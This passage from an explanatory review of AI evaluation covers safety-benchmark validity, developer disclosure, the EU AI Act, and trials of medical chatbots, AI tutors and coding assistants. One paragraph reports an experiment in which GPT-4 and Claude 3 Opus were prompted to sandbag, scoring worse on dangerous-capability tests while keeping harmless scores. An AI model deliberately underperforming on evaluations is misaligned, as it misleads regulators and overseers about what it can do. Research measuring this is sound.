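| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
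| Sycophancy | Not just echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They report that Google DeepMind presented results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included those questions only as a check on the ambiguous ones.

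A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a model repeats fewer falsehoods because it is more capable, its users benefit, but the score isn't evidence that anyone worked on safety. The models also differed greatly in size, which tends to inflate such correlations, as it did in HELM.

The negative correlations are more troubling because the more capable models of 2024 gave users more flattering answers and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A single average over all these benchmarks could have stayed level while both problems got worse.

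Newer work finds that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, and for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared label did. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate because "bias" covers many things, but in that case a company that reports one bias score has tested only one of them. In recent commercial releases, that score is often BBQ accuracy, which may reflect reasoning more than bias.

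Desai and colleagues also found that models with high refusal scores tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmless requests. A model that refused every request would get full marks on a refusal benchmark despite being useless.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks score answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that draw on AI companies' usage policies and scored the answers to each one's prompts with all five scoring methods. The table shows the results for 13 open models' answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

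| Marking method | What counts against the model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Largely complying against company policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The answers were identical each time. Across the whole experiment, for eight of the 13 models, changing the marking method altered the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did.

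The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across methods, but the ones in the middle moved around, and a model adapted for finance ranged over nine places. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. This makes sense because whether giving out someone's address is harmful depends on who is asking and why, and an isolated prompt rarely includes that information.

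One response is to make narrower claims. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) treats safety as too broad to validate as one construct. It examines whether HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks averaged in HELM Safety, measures a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

Even a valid test of one harm can miss others. Yu and colleagues classified 81% of their 210 benchmarks as testing only risks that researchers already understood, using prompts fixed in advance. Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can write a question about a danger nobody has thought of. But 33 of the benchmarks searched for new ways to trigger known problems, for example by having a program repeatedly rewrite the prompts, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

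The severity of harm gets even less attention, although a pass rate of 99% may be fine for rude jokes and unacceptable for instructions on making nerve gas. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or policies.

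### What developers report

Some of what the public needs to know can't be learned from a model's answers, such as how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who screened disturbing material. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each one from 0 (no detail) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

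Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64, but the real difference is probably smaller. Reuel and colleagues gave a developer's report a zero for every topic it left out. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a study of bias would count towards bias without getting zeros for the other six topics. The 0.77 is also hard to reconcile with their averages for each type of developer, which range from 0.36 for governments to 0.77 for universities. The scores measure detail, so a thorough account of a bad test would score well.

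Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 3.0 for the two models released at the end of 2021 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. However, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the study's final quarter, so the decline wasn't steady.

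Companies had reported their environmental impact before, so they evidently knew how. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, one person from a commercial developer said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said they now played down bias because of the political climate. The interviewees said sensitive content gets more attention because it can embarrass a company and is easier to measure. Reuel and colleagues did only ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, but the explanation fits the figures.

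### Why benchmarks mislead outside research

Commercial pressure also affects which benchmarks exist and how people use them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications on the failings of benchmarks and sorted the problems into nine groups. Several are technical, such as contamination and poor documentation. Others come from what they call an "incentive gap" between the people who make benchmarks, the companies that advertise with them and the regulators who might rely on them.

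Academics need to publish new methods quickly, and for that a benchmark only has to provide a common basis for comparison. It may not matter much where the data came from. Eriksson and colleagues cite datasets about criminal defendants, which researchers use to compare methods for making algorithms fairer. A paper that uses such a dataset can be excellent research on methods and still do damage if a court treats its results as evidence about real defendants.

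Companies want high scores to attract customers and investors, so they have little reason to publicise a test's weaknesses. Regulation can instead make a company want low scores, so that its model looks incapable of anything dangerous. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. In one experiment described in the review, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless tests.

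Regulators need to know what happens when AI is used, and the available benchmarks may not cover it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that asked medical staff what they wanted from AI and found no benchmarks for the tasks they most urgently needed. They also describe a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately, but had learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance dropped by more than 20%. The program was worst at finding untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital wants to find.

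Eriksson and colleagues selected papers that criticised benchmarks, starting with some well-cited ones and following their references. Their review is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks, but not to how often it does. They conclude that policymakers can't rely mainly on benchmarks for assurance that AI is safe, and call for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark can support a particular use.

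### The "false promise" argument

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's results on safety benchmarks don't indicate how it will behave after release. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses a request, so passing on one prompt doesn't guarantee passing on the next. On this view, regulators who approve models based on benchmarks will end up certifying unsafe ones.

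Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench and put each into 20 formats, varying details like capitalization and the line introducing the task. They sent every version to 11 open models and had GPT-4o mini judge the 35,200 answers. Llama 3 8B answered a question about methods of suicide in one format and refused it in another. Most models' safety scores differed by at least five points between their best and worst formats, and Mixtral 8x7B's differed by 20.

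A five-point gap may be due to chance. If a model's answers vary from run to run, and it is equally likely to succeed or fail on about one request in seven, the best and worst of 20 runs on the same prompts would typically differ by five or six points. Mixtral's gap is too large to explain this way, so format clearly matters for some models. But all 11 are fairly small open models, and a leading commercial model might be more or less sensitive to format.

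The experiment shows that safety scores, like other scores, change with the format, which is a reason to test in many formats and report the worst result as well as the average. It doesn't test the main claim, because it includes no data from real use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use is more relevant to that claim. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of false reassurance. But OpenAI was studying its own models, so this result isn't conclusive either.

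A test can be useful without a complete theory behind it. Regulators approve medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials show how often they help or harm patients like those who will take them, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. Safety benchmarks mostly lack comparable evidence about how a model will affect the people who use it. This supports the conclusion that a benchmark score alone can't certify a model as safe, though a bad score may be reason enough to hold one back. That conclusion is weaker than the one Stanovsky and colleagues draw.

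They propose regulating applications instead. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would need a human expert in charge and audits of real results, while low-risk uses such as summarising text would need only warnings to users. Auditing real results is a good idea, but the scheme suits general-purpose chatbots badly because the same product may summarise a report for one person and talk to another about suicide a minute later. Warnings also do nothing to stop a user who wants help with a crime.

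### Evaluation in the EU's AI Act

The argument applies to the AI Act only as far as the Act relies on benchmarks. Stanovsky and colleagues cite the 2021 proposal for the Act and an American executive order that the Trump administration has since revoked. Eriksson and colleagues find that benchmarks have several roles in the version of the Act that became law. They help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and they are among the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

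Whether a model is considered to have systemic risk usually depends on how much computation the developer used to train it. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the models, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave. These duties apply even if a model scores well on benchmarks.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

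With that much at stake, companies have reason to dispute the details of a test in court. A company facing a fine because 97% of its model's answers were judged unsafe could point out that another published method would have put the figure at 12%. The Commission would need to explain why its definition of an unsafe answer suits the risk in question, and ideally it would have chosen that definition before seeing the results. Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to collect several kinds of evidence, including attempts by experts to break the safeguards and monitoring of models in use.

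### What wider suites and outside tests can fix

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly argue that gaps in coverage are a reason to write more tests. Prandi and colleagues suggest either one benchmark designed around the Code of Practice or a set of specialised ones, such as an isolated environment for testing cyberattacks and interactive scenarios that give an agent the chance to deceive its overseers. Researchers have already built one benchmark, AIR-Bench, from legal and company rules, and Yu and colleagues have designed scenarios for a particular group of users, teenagers. New benchmarks would still need their grading checked, because a suite that covered every category in the Code could give misleading results if its graders were unreliable.

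A benchmark is also more useful when its makers state what they left out, as HELM's did. If a hospital learns that a benchmark excludes long conversations, it knows to test those itself. But only 34% of the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review specify the risks they don't cover. People who quote the scores also tend to omit such statements. Ren and colleagues found that clear usage notes from a benchmark's makers had little effect on the companies that reported results.

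The best argument for shared benchmarks is that outsiders can run them without the developer's approval. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could compare the five marking methods because the benchmarks and the models were openly available. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores for others to reanalyse. In Reuel and colleagues' study, outsiders gave much fuller accounts of bias and unequal performance than developers did. However, the outsiders concentrated on popular American and Chinese models, and people who rely on less prominent ones got much less information.

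Outsiders depend on what companies disclose about energy use, working conditions and training data. Sometimes even developers find it hard to estimate their emissions, because some firms that rent out computing power won't tell customers where the data centre is. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that social-impact evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, the public will get this information mainly where the law requires companies to publish it.

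## What trials and field evidence add to benchmark scores

Benchmarks test models without their users. A hospital or school that picks a chatbot for its score assumes that the score has predictive validity, which here means that people get better results with a high-scoring model than with a weaker one or none. The most direct check is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign who uses the model. A large difference between two big groups is then probably due to the model and how people used it.

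### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford ran such a trial and published it in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

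The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient, in up to two scenarios each. Some could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
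|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 33% of the model users named one, that ratio would mean about 46% of the control group did.

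The table shows where information was lost between users and models. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

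Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

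Simulated patients didn't work much better. Language models playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. The simulation weakly predicted which scenarios real users would handle well, but it did not predict where they would name a relevant condition.

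This is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee useful advice. It is weaker evidence on whether higher-scoring models help people more, because the comparison covered ten medical topics but only three models. The participants were also acting, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic. But the control group was acting too, so this doesn't explain why the people with models did worse.

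All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones may do better. More medical knowledge would hardly help, since the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the facts. Asking better questions and stating conclusions more clearly might help a lot, but MedQA doesn't test either skill.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

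Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Pupils in half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in some of their maths lessons for about eight weeks and gained 0.258 SD more than the rest. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those who used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions gained 0.06–0.08 SD per school year. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors an AI study assistant for their courses. Their paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those instructors' classes than in other sections of the same course.

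| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo, built on OpenAI's technology | GPT-4o with course materials |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons planned by the teacher | One click away during compulsory practice | If they chose to, on the course website |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per classroom | Typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever tried it |
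| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Classes without the assistant |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | Standard maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The Sierra Leone result reflects the combined effect of Gemini, tablets or computers, pair work and a set lesson structure. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but no classroom got the devices and the new lesson structure without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much the model contributed. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plans in advance and had an outside firm set and score the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

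Google and Fab AI also report that pupils who used Gemini for at least 12 hours gained 0.38 SD. That estimate assumes that pupils who used it for less time gained nothing from it. By the report's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, 12 hours of use would produce a gain of about 0.19 SD.

In Tennessee, the AI tutor Khanmigo may have added nothing, since Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what earlier research would predict for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without a tutor. Pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. They didn't use it noticeably more during the roughly two months when it opened automatically on each page.

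The pupils also differed. Everyone in the Tennessee programme had fallen behind in maths. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more, and a pupil one SD below average gained an estimated 0.06 SD or so, which matches the Tennessee result. The match may be a coincidence, but the difference in pupils could explain part of the gap between the two trials.

The Maryland figure is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that so few students used the assistant that one would expect almost no effect. If the whole loss fell on the 15% who tried it, they would each have dropped by about 2.5 SD, which is far too much for a tool that many of them opened only once. Offering the assistant may have changed how instructors or other students behaved. The two groups of instructors may also have graded differently, since chance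 doesn't balance 30 people very well. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of just giving it, so the trial provides little evidence about AI tutoring.

A newer trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), had a better result. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and the researchers measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59.

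These trials suggest that a school should consider how pupils will come to use the tutor before it considers benchmark scores. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging signs of lasting learning when AI help was built into exercises that pupils had to master, though the gains were only marginally significant. None of the trials compared a strong model with a weak one in the same kind of lesson, so they don't show that the choice of model is unimportant.

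### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the programmers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

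METR began a larger study that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the original trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first study had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

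If programmers keep tasks that AI would speed up out of a study, the study underestimates the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the others. The true saving is 25%, but if she keeps three of those five out of the study, the measured saving is 14%. METR thinks that programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but its data are only weak evidence of how much faster.

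METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest study, avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. People had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing two models as people use them is close to what a test of predictive validity needs. But the study was a pilot with one task, and it didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

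### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR compared benchmark results with human decisions more directly by asking maintainers to review SWE-bench Verified fixes without telling them which were written by AI. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were.

The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets 50%. Approval averaged 24 points below the benchmark score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

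Some rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Approval seemed to rise about ten points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference largely disappears among models that led the field when released.

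Automatic tests can also reject valid fixes, as OpenAI found in many of the hardest tasks. But when METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, they found a valid fix for only one task. So for an ordinary task in this benchmark, a pass was probably less reliable than a fail in 2025.

### Records of real use

Researchers can also study what people do with AI at work, outside the arranged conditions of a trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at new adopters with changes at companies that had not yet adopted the tools.

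Programmers wrote more code with AI, but the companies' output of finished software rose by less. With AI agents, reviewing code became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This fits what METR's maintainers found. A coding benchmark scored by automatic tests would miss this extra review work because the tests don't take up a reviewer's time.

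Usage records cover far more people than any trial and show how people use AI in practice. Their weakness is that people choose whether to use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been keener on maths. Chen and Stratton's design deals with part of this problem, but a company might still adopt AI just as it reorganises its teams.

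Records also don't show whether an answer was right or what the user did with it. The companies that run the models hold the most complete records, and outsiders can rarely check what the companies publish about those records.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Since autumn 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees. The aim is to let evaluators see evidence that Anthropic won't publish because it is commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model.

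*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can demand cuts in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

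METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could cut anything from the report that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the October terms describe. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

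*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Even with inside access, the estimate depended heavily on how the team combined benchmark scores, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

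Embedded assessors can learn things that no outside test could reveal, such as how a company uses its unreleased models and whether its staff follow their own safety rules. Readers have to take more on trust, because nobody else can repeat the work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, which can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and the right to criticise cuts in public answers part of the complaint. It doesn't give METR any power to make Anthropic change course. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to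 Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Anthropic says it is also talking to Hugging Face about evaluation work.)

### Cost and delay

Trials with people needn't be very expensive. The Oxford team paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in all, far less than it cost to query commercial models for HELM. Staff and time are the larger demands, particularly for trials in schools, and the Tennessee trial ran for two school years.

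Models are often out of date by the time trial results appear. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. The Maryland trial tested GPT-4o in autumn 2025, and its results came out in October 2026. Google published faster. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, shows that data collection in Sierra Leone ended on December 10, 2025, and the technical report is dated May 15. But Gemini changed during the trial, and pupils used the new version for the last three weeks.

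The 34.5% from Oxford applies to three models from 2024 and shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of people using a current chatbot. The observation that patients leave out important symptoms will probably stay true for longer, because it is about people.

Researchers can also keep adding models to a trial as companies release them. *StudentBench* (2026) describes a study that does this. It randomly assigns learners to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and scores each AI tutor by how much its learners improve on questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate schools. Learners don't know which model they have. Each new model needs a new group of learners, so this will always be slower than running a question set. With enough models, though, such a study could show whether models with higher benchmark scores teach better. The Oxford trial tested only three models, too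 few to show whether those with higher scores give better medical advice.
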